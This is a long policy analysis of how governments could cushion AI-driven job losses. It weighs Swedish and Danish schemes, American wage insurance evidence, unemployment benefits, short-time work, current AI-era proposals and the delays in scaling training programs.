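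Earlier local crises give some reason to spend more. *Long‐term effects of public policy for displaced workers in Sweden* examined people who lost their jobs at the Uddevalla shipyard and in the northern iron mines in the 1980s. Both groups got extraordinary help, and years later they were doing better than workers from other closures without it. The groups came from different towns and years, so local recoveries could explain some of the difference.

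Research on layoffs could also help the councils decide whom to help most. *Structural Transformation of the Swedish Labor Market* (2023), a report from the Stockholm policy institute SNS, finds that older and less educated factory workers in rural areas lose the most, especially in layoffs that are large for the local labor market. It recommends that governments target help at these workers as soon as they get notice. Job losses from AI would hit other people, and if they came mainly through slower hiring, beginners who never got a job would receive no notice and have no coach.

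### Paying people to study

Since October 2022 Sweden has also paid experienced workers to go back to school, whether or not they have lost their jobs. Transition study support replaces up to 80 percent of a person's pay for up to 44 weeks of full-time study. A cap limits the grant for higher earners, but they can borrow more, and some get a supplement from their job security council. Applicants must have worked for about eight years and choose a course that would strengthen their position in the labor market.

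More than 47,000 people applied for the study support scheme (omställningsstudiestöd) in its first year, when there was money for almost 9,000 (Omställningsfonden, *Längtan efter livslångt lärande*, 2023). Yet the agency that runs the scheme spent only SEK 625 million of its SEK 1,360 million budget for 2023, mainly because applications took so long to process (SNS, *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet*, 2024). The education minister blamed the delays on complicated rules, a short preparation time and high demand (Utbildningsdepartementet, *Förseningar i handläggning av omställningsstudiestöd*, 2024).

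The scheme recovered slowly. The number of recipients rose from about 5,200 in 2023 to 20,900 in 2025, according to *Årsredovisning 2025* from CSN, the student aid agency. The average wait for a decision fell from 227 days in 2024 to 81 days in 2025. Even in the April 2025 round, CSN decided only 63 percent of applications before the courses began. Workers can't easily quit a job or turn down an offer before they know whether they will get the grant.

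The delay arises partly because the grant depends on past pay, so CSN has to ask the social insurance agency to establish each applicant's yearly income (Försäkringskassan, *Uppdrag att effektivisera processen om fastställande av årlig inkomst gällande omställningsstudiestöd*, 2026). Staff also make every decision by hand, whereas computers handle about half of the applications for ordinary student aid. CSN warns that waits will lengthen again because the money for running the scheme is uncertain.

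An American government that wanted to start a similar scheme should build the payment system before the layoffs. Sweden's scheme took three years to reach about 0.4 percent of the labor force, even though the country already had a national student aid agency and income records for the whole population.

Research on the scheme has so far dealt mostly with who applies and who gets in. It doesn't show whether students end up in better jobs. Of those studying, 65 percent are women, 44 percent attend vocational colleges, and 40 percent attend universities. Many probably want a better career and have a secure job to return to, so the scheme may not benefit those who most need to change occupation.

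### How Denmark does it

Denmark protects workers' incomes more than their jobs, an approach known as flexicurity. Employers can dismiss workers fairly easily, unemployment insurance replaces up to 90 percent of earlier pay for up to two years, and recipients must search for work and take part in programs. Swedish law, by contrast, generally requires firms to dismiss their newest workers first, and unions and employers provide much of the help while people are still working out their notice.

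Danish flexicurity gives office workers less generous benefits, but more protection from dismissal, than its reputation suggests. Benefits are capped at about 21,000 kroner a month, so someone who earned 45,000 gets less than half their former pay. Salaried employees are entitled to three months' notice after six months in the job, rising to six months' notice after about nine years. A Danish accountant whose employer replaced her with software would therefore have some time to look for work on full pay, followed by a steep drop in income.

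Some good evidence supports the active part of the system. In Danish experiments that Andersson reviews, individual meetings with a caseworker every two weeks increased the time people later spent in work, mostly because men kept their new jobs longer. Some of that gain may have come from displacing other jobseekers, as it did in the two-county Danish program. Flexicurity makes it easier to change jobs when employers are hiring, but it doesn't make them hire, and Danish unemployment still roughly doubled in the two years after the 2008 financial crisis.

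### Would wage solidarity help with AI?

Wage solidarity would reduce the pay that some workers lose when they change jobs. An American paralegal who becomes a home health aide now loses more than 40 percent of her pay. If aides earned more and paralegals less, she would lose less and might accept the new job sooner. Narrower pay gaps would last as long as the wage agreements did, whereas wage insurance covers part of the loss for a limited time. The aides' higher wages would still need funding, and for home care that money often comes from the government.

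National bargaining could also spread the gains from AI beyond the firms that use it best. Equitable Growth (2021) compares Germany with France. Many German firms left sector-wide agreements and pay fell behind productivity, while France kept its agreements and pay followed productivity more closely. Other differences between the two countries may explain part of this. But a receptionist at a firm that uses little AI can claim a share of another firm's profits only if her pay depends on a wider agreement.

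The main objection is that, with AI, strong firms may not need more people. In the two-firm example, suppose that software could do the 100 new jobs at the strong firm for $80 a day each, although the firm still needs its original workers. The firm would buy the software instead of hiring. Output would still rise to $27,500, so judged by productivity, the policy would have worked. But the 100 people from the weak firm would have no jobs to move to, and total wages would fall by half to $11,000.

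Supporters can reply that Sweden also relied on employers other than its strong firms, since public hiring provided nearly all the new jobs for women. A government could likewise hire more people in care and teaching. Wage solidarity would then mean raising pay in public services, and taxes on the firms that gain from AI would have to supply much of the money.

Higher pay at the bottom could also speed up automation. If software cost $100 a day per job, the weak firm in the example would keep its workers at $90 but replace them at the common wage of $110. If software cost $120, the strong firm would replace its workers at $130 but keep them at $110. A common wage therefore makes automation more likely for low-paid jobs and less likely for well-paid ones. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are well paid, so narrower pay gaps might slow the loss of analysts' jobs while speeding up the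 loss of customer service jobs. If AI did the work for a few dollars a day, both firms would automate with or without a common wage.

Tight budgets would be a mistake if AI layoffs reduced spending. Rehn and Meidner designed them for a country with labor shortages and rising prices, and left room for extra spending in a slump. A government could therefore drop the tight budgets and keep equal pay and active labor market programs.

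The need for strong unions is harder to get around. In 1990 more than 90 percent of Swedish employees belonged to a union, while about 10 percent of American employees do today, and only about 6 percent in the private sector. Bengtsson's *Origins of the Swedish wage bargaining model* traces the system's development from the 1930s to the 1950s, and pay gaps did not narrow much until the late 1960s. According to TUAC's *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, the councils also depend on high bargaining coverage, and they build on legal protection against dismissal instead of replacing it.

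Governments can get wide coverage faster by law than by waiting for unions to recruit half the workforce. Few French workers belong to unions, but the state extends sector agreements to nearly all employers. California took a smaller step in 2023 with a law that raised pay at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour and created a council of workers, employers and officials to set later increases. But these laws don't create a union movement that can ask its best-paid members to accept smaller raises, an ability Sweden's unions eventually lost.

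### Recent agreements on AI

Most recent agreements on AI and automation protect people in their present jobs or share gains within one company. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract in February 2025 that raises pay by 62 percent, bars fully automated equipment, and ties some new machines to extra jobs. Video game performers ended a long strike that July with an agreement that requires companies to get their consent before using digital replicas of them. Rehn and Meidner would have wanted the ports to modernize and the union to negotiate good jobs elsewhere for the dockworkers.

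The clearest agreement on sharing AI profits is at SK Hynix, a South Korean company that makes memory chips for AI data centers. In September 2025, it agreed with its unions to pay employees 10 percent of its operating profit each year for ten years. For 2025, that came to more than $80,000 per employee. Workers at its suppliers, or at a call center that was cutting staff because of AI, had no claim to this money. Under wage solidarity, SK Hynix's workers would have taken smaller raises, and its shareholders would have kept the difference unless a tax or something like Meidner's funds had captured it.

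Sweden now has a compromise between the two. Since 1997, unions and employers in export industries have negotiated first, and the rest of the labor market mostly follows the wage increase they agree on, which in 2025 was 6.4 percent over two years. Local negotiators can then adjust pay at each workplace. *The Scandinavian model* (Barth, Moene and Willumsen, 2014) credits this two-tier arrangement with combining efficient firms and small pay gaps. If AI raised productivity in Swedish factories, a nursing aide could get part of the gain through the next national wage increase. If the gains came mainly in banks and software firms, that increase might hardly change, because it depends on what exporting manufacturers can afford.

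## Wage insurance, income support and shorter hours

Wage solidarity reduces the pay cut workers take when they change jobs, but Sweden needed decades and strong unions to build it. A government can introduce wage insurance, which covers part of an individual worker's pay cut, without strong unions or decades of work.

Wage insurance usually pays workers who take a lower-paid job half the gap between their old and new pay for two years. Suppose a marketing analyst earning $80,000 loses her job and takes one at $55,000. She would get $12,500 a year, half of the $25,000 gap, bringing her income to $67,500 for two years, after which it would fall to $55,000.

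Unemployment benefits stop when a person finds work, whereas wage insurance starts then. Suppose the analyst could accept the $55,000 job today, or search for three more months, collect $6,000 in benefits and then start a job at $60,000. Her income over the next two years would be:

| | Accept $55,000 now | Wait for $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without wage insurance | $110,000 | $111,000 |
| With wage insurance | $135,000 | $128,500 |

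Wage insurance replaces the worker's small incentive to wait with a larger incentive to start now. But she then earns $5,000 a year less for as long as she stays in the worse job. Economists therefore expected wage insurance to get people back to work sooner, but worried that it would leave them in worse jobs.

### The American scheme

The United States ran wage insurance within Trade Adjustment Assistance, first as a pilot and from 2009 in a permanent form, until the program closed to new workers in 2022. It covered people aged 50 or over and paid half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. People whose new jobs paid more than $50,000 were ineligible, so the analyst would not have qualified. Between 2009 and 2011 the limits were higher, at $12,000 in benefits and $55,000 in wages. She would have just qualified then, but would have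 used up the money in under a year.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had applied for trade assistance. They compared people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who were slightly younger when they lost theirs. The younger workers could get the program's training and longer unemployment benefits but not wage insurance, as they explain on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. Comparing people who collected the payments with people who didn't would mislead, since only those who took a pay cut could collect.

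Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, and it draws people out of work. To remove that effect, Hyman and colleagues compared workers from approved firms with workers whose firms had applied and been rejected. Two years after the layoff, employment jumped by 8.8 percentage points at age 50 in the approved group and fell by 7.7 points in the rejected group, a difference of 16.5 points.

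Nearly half of that estimate comes from the rejected firms, so it depends on their workers being a fair comparison. A check at age 55 suggests they are. Disability rules loosen again at 55 while wage insurance stays the same, and employment among the approved workers fell at that age by about as much as it had among the rejected workers at 50. Even without the comparison, the 8.8-point effect is several times that of a typical training course and arrives much sooner.

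Eligibility for wage insurance raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. Eligible workers spent about three months less out of work. Over four years, they earned $18,260 more, not counting the insurance payments, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Their first new jobs paid no less, probably because employers make worse offers to people who have been out of work longer, so starting sooner made up for being less choosy.

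Hyman and colleagues also found that the effect on employment disappeared by the fourth year. Wage insurance led people to return to work sooner but did not increase the number who returned. About 80 percent of workers found a job at some point in those four years, with or without it. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industry either, although supporters had hoped the payments would help people move into growing ones.

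Some of the early gain may arise because workers under 50, the comparison group, had to train to keep their longer unemployment benefits, which may have delayed their return to work. The researchers got similar results when they simulated less generous benefits, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it. They also focused on firms where they expected many workers to claim wage insurance, and the estimated four-year earnings gain ranged from about $12,000 to $22,000 depending on how strictly they selected those firms.

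### What it cost, and whether it would scale

Payments averaged about $2,970 per eligible worker, since many never claimed them, and administration added roughly $150. The government gained about $10,800 per eligible worker from higher tax receipts and lower spending on unemployment benefits, for a net gain of about $7,700 on these figures.

A national scheme would probably save less. Slightly over half of the savings came from paying less in unemployment benefits, which workers on trade assistance could draw for far longer than most people can. If benefits end after six months, getting someone back to work in month ten instead of month thirteen doesn't reduce spending on benefits.

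Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for the scheme, and employers didn't know who they were. If every displaced worker had wage insurance, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up part of the difference. Crowding out could also have inflated the measured gain, if 50-year-olds took jobs from the 49-year-olds in the comparison group. But the effect was no different in counties with high and low unemployment, which is a modestly good sign for using wage insurance in a slump.

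Two foreign schemes did much less than the American one, and their rules may explain why. Canada tested a payment covering 75 percent of the gap between a worker's old and new pay, but workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. More than 30 percent of the eligible Americans who found new jobs took longer than that. Germany made people apply before they started the new job, and few did. Even in the United States, only about half of eligible workers in one survey had heard of the American scheme.

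*Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia records, suggested that wage insurance and training might lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run. The later work argues that the earlier method understated the effect of wage insurance because it compared workers in their early fifties with workers in their late forties, and employment falls with age anyway. Even if the long-run results are similar, wage insurance has the advantage of acting within months.

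For office workers displaced by AI, the most obvious limit of wage insurance is how briefly it pays. If an analyst's pay stays $25,000 lower for ten years, she loses $250,000, and an uncapped scheme pays her $25,000 in total. Wage insurance also can't create vacancies or help a graduate who never got a first job.

The cost would be manageable even in the fast scenario, in which AI displaces 2 million people a year. If half of them took jobs paying $16,000 a year less on average, they would each collect about $8,000 a year for two years. The scheme would then cost $16 billion a year once it was fully running, about two-thirds of what the United States spends on all active labor market policy. In the very fast scenario, with 5 million people displaced a year, it would cost $40 billion a year, if as many as half could still find jobs.

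### What longer unemployment benefits do

Unemployment insurance gives people time to look for work, and when benefits last longer, people tend to use some of the extra time. In older American data, Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer found that each extra week of available benefits lengthened the average time people received them by about a day. At that rate, thirteen more weeks of benefits would add roughly two weeks.

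The effect on the whole economy can be much smaller than this effect on one person, for the same reason that job-search programs work less well at scale. If a recipient puts off applying, another jobseeker may get the job. After 2008, Congress extended benefits in some states to as long as 99 weeks. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared states that got longer extensions only because early unemployment figures had been wrong, and estimated that going from 26 to 99 weeks raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points. Anthropic relies on this study, and on research from the pandemic, for its view that longer benefits in a slump barely discourage searching while helping families pay for essentials.

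Longer unemployment benefits let people turn down poor job offers, but they also lengthen the time out of work, which makes later offers worse. Austrian workers who became eligible for nine more weeks of benefits took jobs paying about half a percent more, according to Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber. In Germany, Johannes Schmieder and colleagues estimated that each extra month out of work lowered later pay by about 0.8 percent. Both effects are small, so a government shouldn't count on longer benefits to restore an analyst's old salary.

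The results for total earnings are better. Ko (2024), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Attenuate the Scarring Effect?*, compared American states as they changed their unemployment insurance rules and found that 13 more weeks of benefits reduced displaced workers' earnings losses by 10 to 15 percent over ten years. Nearly all of this came from more hours of work rather than higher hourly pay. States change these rules when their economies change, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomized experiment.

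These studies concern people who received benefits, and many displaced workers would not. Casselman (2026), in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*, reports that benefits are usually capped at 26 weeks and that labor experts doubt the system would cover many of those most at risk from AI. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that eligible people often don't apply, because the rules confuse them or the process is too complicated. Gig workers often don't qualify.

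Unemployment benefits are small relative to professional salaries. In 2025, Florida paid at most $275 a week, and for only 12 weeks when unemployment was low. That would replace about 18 percent of the weekly pay of someone earning $80,000 a year, which is about $1,540.

### Why training needs an income

A laid-off claims clerk who starts 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in January and retrains from March to September runs out of benefits in early July. She then has to cover two months of rent and food before she can start looking for work in her new field, and a tuition voucher doesn't help with that. If she has no savings, dropping out to take the first available job is a reasonable choice.

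The first trade assistance law, passed in 1962, was designed to avoid this. Its allowances, combined with unemployment insurance, could replace up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. Equitable Growth concludes from this that payments and training should go together.

When benefits are tied too tightly to training, people enroll for the wrong reason. In Sweden in the 1990s, people joined courses to renew their benefits. Paying benefits for long enough to finish a course, whether or not the person enrolls, avoids this problem. It gives people who need a nursing assistant's certificate time to earn one, without giving people who could find work now a reason to take a course instead.

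### Short-time work

Under short-time work, an employer cuts hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims adjusters who each take home $4,000 a month, and a fall in business cuts their work by 40 percent. If the insurer dismissed 40 of them, in Germany each would normally get unemployment benefits worth 60 percent of their take-home pay, or $2,400, for a total of $96,000 a month.

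Alternatively, the insurer could cut everyone's hours by 40 percent. Each adjuster would earn $2,400 for the hours worked, and the state would replace 60 percent of the $1,600 in lost pay, bringing the total to $3,360. This would also cost the state $96,000 a month, but all 100 people would keep their jobs. If business recovered in six months, the insurer could restore their hours without finding and training new staff.

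European governments used short-time work schemes heavily in 2020. About 6 million Germans were on short-time work that April, nearly a fifth of all employees. The OECD counted around 50 million jobs on such schemes across its members by May, about ten times as many as in the 2008 financial crisis. German unemployment rose by roughly a percentage point in 2020, while the American rate jumped to 14.8 percent. Part of that difference is statistical, because people on short-time work count as employed even if they work no hours.

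Some employers who use a short-time work scheme would have kept their staff anyway, so the number of jobs on the scheme overstates the number saved. Pierre Cahuc, Francis Kramarz and Sandra Nevoux found that the French scheme saved jobs during the 2008 crisis only in firms that had lost a large share of their revenue, where the cost per job saved was very low. In 2020 the United States mostly chose forgivable loans to small businesses. David Autor and colleagues estimated that these preserved 2 to 3 million job-years at a cost of $169,000 to $258,000 each. The cost was high because most of the money went to firms or workers who didn't need it to keep the job going.

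Short-time work suits a temporary fall in demand. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied its use in Italy during the long slump after 2008. Firms that could use the scheme cut hours per worker by about 40 percent and kept correspondingly more workers. But the workers' advantage disappeared when the payments stopped, and much of the money had gone to low-productivity firms.

If AI permanently took over 40 percent of the insurer's work, the state would go on paying $1.15 million a year to keep 100 people partly employed in a shrinking occupation, and they would have little reason to leave it. A time-limited version could still be useful because the adjusters would have 16 free hours a week to train, on 84 percent of their old income and with no gap between jobs. However, only a minority of German firms have used short-time work for training.

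A permanently shorter working week spreads the remaining work without a subsidy, but someone has to bear the cost. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of the work of 100 people. The firm can keep 80 of them on 40 hours or all 100 on 32. If weekly pay stays the same, the firm pays for the software but saves nothing on wages. If pay falls with hours, a worker earning $80,000 a year drops to $64,000.

France cut its legal workweek from 40 hours to 39 in 1982, with most workers' monthly pay unchanged. Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that 2 to 4 percent of the affected workers lost their jobs as a result. Productivity gains from AI could make a shorter week more affordable than it was in 1982. But a firm that gave all of those gains to its staff as shorter hours would have higher costs than rivals that cut jobs, so the shorter week would have to apply to the whole industry.

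### What people propose for AI

Most of the American measures that people now discuss for AI are not law.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance, up to 26 weeks in most states | Law |
| Extra weeks when a state's unemployment is high | Law since 1970 |
| Short-time work (called work sharing) | Law in about half the states, with little use |
| Investment accounts for newborns | Law |
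| Wage insurance for workers displaced by trade | Closed to new workers since 2022 |
| Wage insurance for workers displaced by AI | Proposed |
| Automatic, uniform extensions of unemployment benefits | Proposed |
| Payments to jobseekers whose benefits ran out or who never qualified | Proposed |
| Tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff | Proposed |

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policy ideas into four groups. "Brakes" slow automation, "steers" influence workers' and employers' choices, "buffers" soften the loss of income, and "shifts" change the role of paid work, for example through a shorter week or wider ownership of AI companies. The report describes the national debate as "a soup, not a plan" and sees more activity in the states, where policymakers are working on a right to retraining and rules that keep humans involved in automated decisions. The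 grouping is useful mainly because it separates measures that would help next year from those that would take a decade.

Several plans include wage insurance. Robert Litan, who has argued for it since the 1980s, set out the details and costs of a broader "transition insurance" in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026). The *AI Disruption Plan* from the centrist think tank Third Way combines federal wage insurance with a national unemployment benefit that would expand automatically in bad times. In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu proposes "AI Adjustment Insurance", which would give people displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. If joblessness became widespread and lasting, she would shift the emphasis from getting people into work toward guaranteeing an income.

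Anthropic ties its June 2026 proposals to the unemployment rate. At about 5 percent, it wants wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations and investment accounts for all Americans. It also suggests tax credits for firms that move workers into substantially different roles, but warns that such credits invite fraud and can prop up weak firms. At about 10 percent, unemployment benefits would lengthen automatically. Monthly payments would go to people who had exhausted those benefits and to new entrants who had searched for work without success, including the graduates whom wage insurance misses. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, benefits would move toward a flat amount for everyone, regardless of past earnings.

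Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since under its framework the government would pay for most of the response. The company says it will pay its fair share. It lists taxes on AI use among the options for the worst case, but does not yet advocate a particular tax. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, suggests that giving shares to the public when the company lists on the stock market would be a better test of its intentions.

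The same newsletter criticizes using the unemployment rate as the trigger, because people who stop looking for work, or never start, don't count as unemployed. In November 2026 the unemployment rate fell even though employers cut jobs, so a benefit tied to that rate alone would have moved further from its trigger. Anthropic also tells governments to watch participation, wages and underemployment, but it attaches no measures to them.

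Equitable Growth is more concerned with who would qualify. Its November 2026 paper, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not justify waiting. Its March paper explains what went wrong when aid depended on the cause of a layoff. Officials approved none of the 26 applications for trade assistance in the program's first six years. They approved 81 percent in 1980, then fewer than 15 percent over the next two years, under a new president.

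Proving that AI caused a job loss would be harder still. If an insurer buys claims software in the same quarter that it loses a big customer, nobody can say which of the two led it to lay off a particular adjuster. Equitable Growth therefore wants generous help for all displaced workers, with extra support for those hit especially hard by AI, and automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations. It also points out that giving a well-paid analyst replaced by software much more than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason would be perverse.

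Helping everyone who loses a job costs more than helping only those displaced by AI. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people a year, compared with 2 million a year displaced in the fast AI scenario and 5 million in the very fast one. Most of the 20 million find similar work fairly soon. Wage insurance suits this situation better than most benefits because it pays only people whose new job pays less than their old one, and no official has to decide why they lost the old job.

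## Adding up the delays and the numbers

A benefit or a training place helps a displaced worker only after somebody has noticed the job losses, Congress has passed a law, an agency has written rules and hired staff, and the worker has enrolled. In past crises, a single step sometimes took governments days and sometimes took them years.

### Noticing the losses and passing a law

The recession of 2007–09 began in December 2007. The committee of economists that dates American recessions announced it a year later, and Congress passed the main stimulus law in February 2009, 14 months after the start. By then unemployment had risen from 5 percent to more than 8 percent. Congress was much faster in March 2020, when it passed a relief law of about $2 trillion one day after the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims in a single week.

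Job loss from AI would probably look more like the slow case, because a hiring slowdown produces no surge of claims. Young workers in exposed occupations began falling behind other workers in late 2022, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not publish their payroll evidence until August 2025. Economists still disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI. Official data can also be missing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped its household survey that month.

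A government can avoid some of this delay by legislating in advance. When a state's unemployment is high, extra weeks of unemployment benefits already start without a new vote. Nothing similar exists for training places or public jobs.

### Turning a law into places

Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how badly this stage can go. Congress created the program in 1962, but officials did not approve the first group of workers until November 1969. A 1974 law loosened the eligibility rules and gave officials 60 days to decide each case, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. Still, many workers waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help, according to Equitable Growth. In the 1980s states had to apply for administrative money every year, which kept them from hiring permanent staff. Officials took more than three years to write the guidelines for a later loan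 program, for communities that lost jobs under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and start paying out.

The 2009 stimulus law moved faster because it mostly enlarged programs that already existed. Its more generous trade assistance rules took effect in three months. About 280,000 workers qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, compared with an average of 130,000 a year from 2004 to 2006, though the recession accounts for part of the increase.

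Two British pandemic schemes show what slows a government down. Britain announced its furlough scheme, a form of short-time work, on March 20, 2020, and opened it to claims a month later. By early May it covered almost 9 million jobs. The tax authority paid employers using payroll records it already held. That July Britain announced Kickstart, which paid for six-month jobs for people aged 16 to 24 on benefits. The government hoped for 250,000 jobs by the end of 2021. The first participants started in November 2020, and about 163,000 had started by the time Kickstart closed in March 2022. By then British employers had a record number of vacancies, and many young people could have found work without the scheme.

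Furlough only required transferring money, while Kickstart required an employer to design each job, officials to approve it, and a caseworker to find someone to fill it.

### How long each instrument takes

Once places exist, each worker still has to wait. The laid-off claims clerk needed two months to enroll and six months to finish her course, and then she has to find a job. In November 2025 half of unemployed Americans had been looking for less than 9.5 weeks, but the average was 23 weeks because a minority had been looking for a very long time (Haver Analytics). The usual gain from training appears in the second year, counted from the end of the course by Card and colleagues and from the lottery in American trials.

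The table measures delays from the date a law passes. The ranges are rough, and the one for job-search help is a judgment about how long it takes to hire and train caseworkers.

| Instrument | From law to large numbers of places | From layoff to full effect | Total | Cases behind the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment benefits | 1–3 months | Pays at once, but moves nobody into work | 1–3 months | US pandemic benefits |
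| Job-search help | 3–12 months | 1–3 months | 4–15 months | Swedish trial, for the effect |
| Wage insurance | 3–12 months | 3–12 months | 6–24 months | US pilot, which began a year after its 2002 law, and the 2009 expansion |
| Hiring subsidies | 12–20 months | At once | 12–20 months | Kickstart, US subsidized jobs after 2009 |
| Public jobs | 2–30 months | At once | 2–30 months | Civil Works Administration, India's rural guarantee |
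| Ordinary training | 6–24 months | 14–32 months | 2 to 4½ years | US trials, the larger international review |
| Sector programs | 2–5 years | 14–32 months | 3 to 8 years | Attempts to copy leading programs |

Suppose AI starts eliminating 5 million American jobs a year in January 2028, the very fast speed, and Congress reacts as it did to the 2007 recession, passing a law in March 2029. Colleges and local offices would add courses over the next ten months, and a large first class would start in January 2030, just after the last of the 10 million jobs had gone. The usual gain from that class would appear in 2031. At the fast speed, 2 million jobs a year, only 4 million of the jobs would be gone when the class started, so the new courses would be ready before most of the workers lost their jobs.

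Preparation would therefore help most when job loss is slow enough for training to matter. Equitable Growth recommends a legal limit on the number of days between a layoff and approval for aid. It also recommends starting help when a job becomes likely to disappear, rather than when it does. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, so a clerk who enrolled on the day of the notice would be two months ahead of one who waited for the layoff.

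### How many people would be out of work at once

Delay matters less if people find work quickly on their own. Imagine a city where 300 people lose their jobs every month and each jobless person has a one in six chance of finding work that month. The number of jobless people settles at 1,800, because a sixth of them, or 300, then find work each month, as many as lose their jobs.

The general rule has the same form. Let D be the number of people displaced in a year, f the yearly rate at which jobless people normally find work, and e the amount that programs add to that rate. If N is the number of displaced people without work, N changes each year by D − (f + e)N. It stops changing when

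N = D/(f + e).

The one in six chance each month corresponds to an f of 2 a year, so the average person is out of work for half a year. At that rate, N moves about 86 percent of the way to its final level within a year.

The American labor force was about 170.5 million in November 2026, judging by the October count and the drop that Rainey reports. Suppose AI displaces an extra 2 percent of it each year, or 3.41 million people, a pace between the fast and very fast speeds. If the job-finding rate, f, is 2 and programs have no effect, about 1.7 million displaced people are out of work at any time, which adds 1 percentage point to unemployment. If programs raise f by 5 percent, to 2.1, the addition falls to 0.95 points. If f halves because employers are hiring less, the addition doubles to 2 points.

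| Addition to unemployment, in percentage points | 0.5% displaced a year | 2% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 2 (half a year without work on average) | 0.25 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| f = 2, programs add 5 percent | 0.24 | 0.95 | 2.4 |
| f = 1 (one year) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| f = 1, programs add 5 percent | 0.48 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| f = 0.5 (two years) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 |

A 5 percent rise in the job-finding rate would be a good result for a national program. It would happen, for example, if a quarter of all displaced people got help that let them find work 20 percent faster without taking jobs from anyone else. In the 2 percent case, that rise would leave about 80,000 fewer people out of work, while halving f would leave 1.7 million more out of work, about twenty times as many. A fall of just under 5 percent in the normal job-finding rate would cancel the programs' whole contribution.

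### Which job-finding rate to expect

The average search of 23 weeks in late 2025 implies an f of about 2.3 for unemployed people in general. Displaced workers find jobs more slowly. Among long-serving Americans who lost their jobs in the three years before January 2024, about two-thirds were working again by that date. If they lost their jobs at an even pace, that share implies an f of a little under 1, even in a strong labor market. Some had retired, so the rate for people who still wanted work was probably between 1 and 2.

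In a slump, f falls sharply. The average spell of unemployment lengthened from about 17 weeks in 2007 to about 40 weeks in 2011, which means f fell by more than half. In the summer of 2009 there were more than six unemployed people for every vacancy.

The US now has more job openings than unemployed people. Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026) gives the government's latest count, compared with about 7.1 million people unemployed that month. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings rose from September by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. That is good news for the analysts and accountants whom AI might displace, but the hiring rate didn't change, and fewer workers quit, which usually means they see fewer chances elsewhere.

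Economists at Anthropic have modeled what could happen if AI came to outperform people at most knowledge work and spread quickly. 葛 (2026), in *程序员转行电工？*, a story from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes their extreme scenario, in which knowledge workers fall from 62.2 percent of the labor force to 48.7 percent by 2030. Of that 13.5-percentage-point drop, 5.2 points are people who move into other jobs, such as nursing or electrical work, and 8.3 points, or about 14 million people, are still between jobs.

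If those losses came evenly over four years, the implied f would be only about 0.27, or nearly four years to find a new job. If most came near the end, the implied f would be higher, because people would have had less time to look. The model leaves out government responses and assumes that robots don't take over physical work, so it is not a forecast. But it is a useful check on the table, where even the lowest f is almost twice as high.

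### Retraining everyone

Training is the most popular proposal for AI job loss and the easiest to cost. Suppose every displaced person takes an average American training course, which costs $13,000, and the course raises employment by 2.5 percentage points, the middle of the range that Anthropic reports.

| Displaced each year | People trained | Yearly cost | Extra people in work from each year's trainees | Compared with today's 200,000 training vouchers |
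|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the labor force | 0.85 million | $11 billion | 21,000 | 4 times as many places |
| 2% | 3.41 million | $44 billion | 85,000 | 17 times |
| 5% | 8.53 million | $111 billion | 213,000 | 43 times |

The country could afford this. Even $111 billion is less than 0.4 percent of GDP, and adding it to current spending would bring the United States roughly level with the average OECD country. The problem is that the training would help few people find work. In the 2 percent case, one trainee in forty would have a job because of the course, and the other 39 would have found work anyway or would still be without it.

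Training on this scale would reduce employment for the first few years. With six-month courses, about 1.7 million people would be in class at any time. In the earlier example of lock-in, 15 fewer of every 100 trainees had jobs during the course than in the comparison group. At that rate, 256,000 people who would have been working would be studying instead. Each year's graduates would add 85,000 people to employment. Even if that gain appeared on graduation day and never faded, employment would take about three and a half years from the first class to exceed its level without the program. The loss would be smaller in a slump, since fewer of the trainees would have found jobs.

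Governments could limit the loss by choosing who trains. If people first spent three months looking for work with a caseworker's help, many would find jobs, and the courses could go to those who didn't. There is also evidence that training does more for people who have been out of work for some time, but waiting would add three months to the delay.

### What exists today

WIOA in its present form couldn't absorb a wave of job loss like this. Average-priced courses for the 3.41 million people in the 2 percent case would cost almost 90 times the $500 million now spent on its training vouchers.

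Community colleges would have to provide most of the classrooms. They enroll roughly 5 to 6 million students in courses for credit, many of them part-time, so adding 1.7 million full-time students would be a huge expansion, though a conceivable one over several years. The colleges would also be competing with hospitals and contractors for people who could teach nursing and electrical work.

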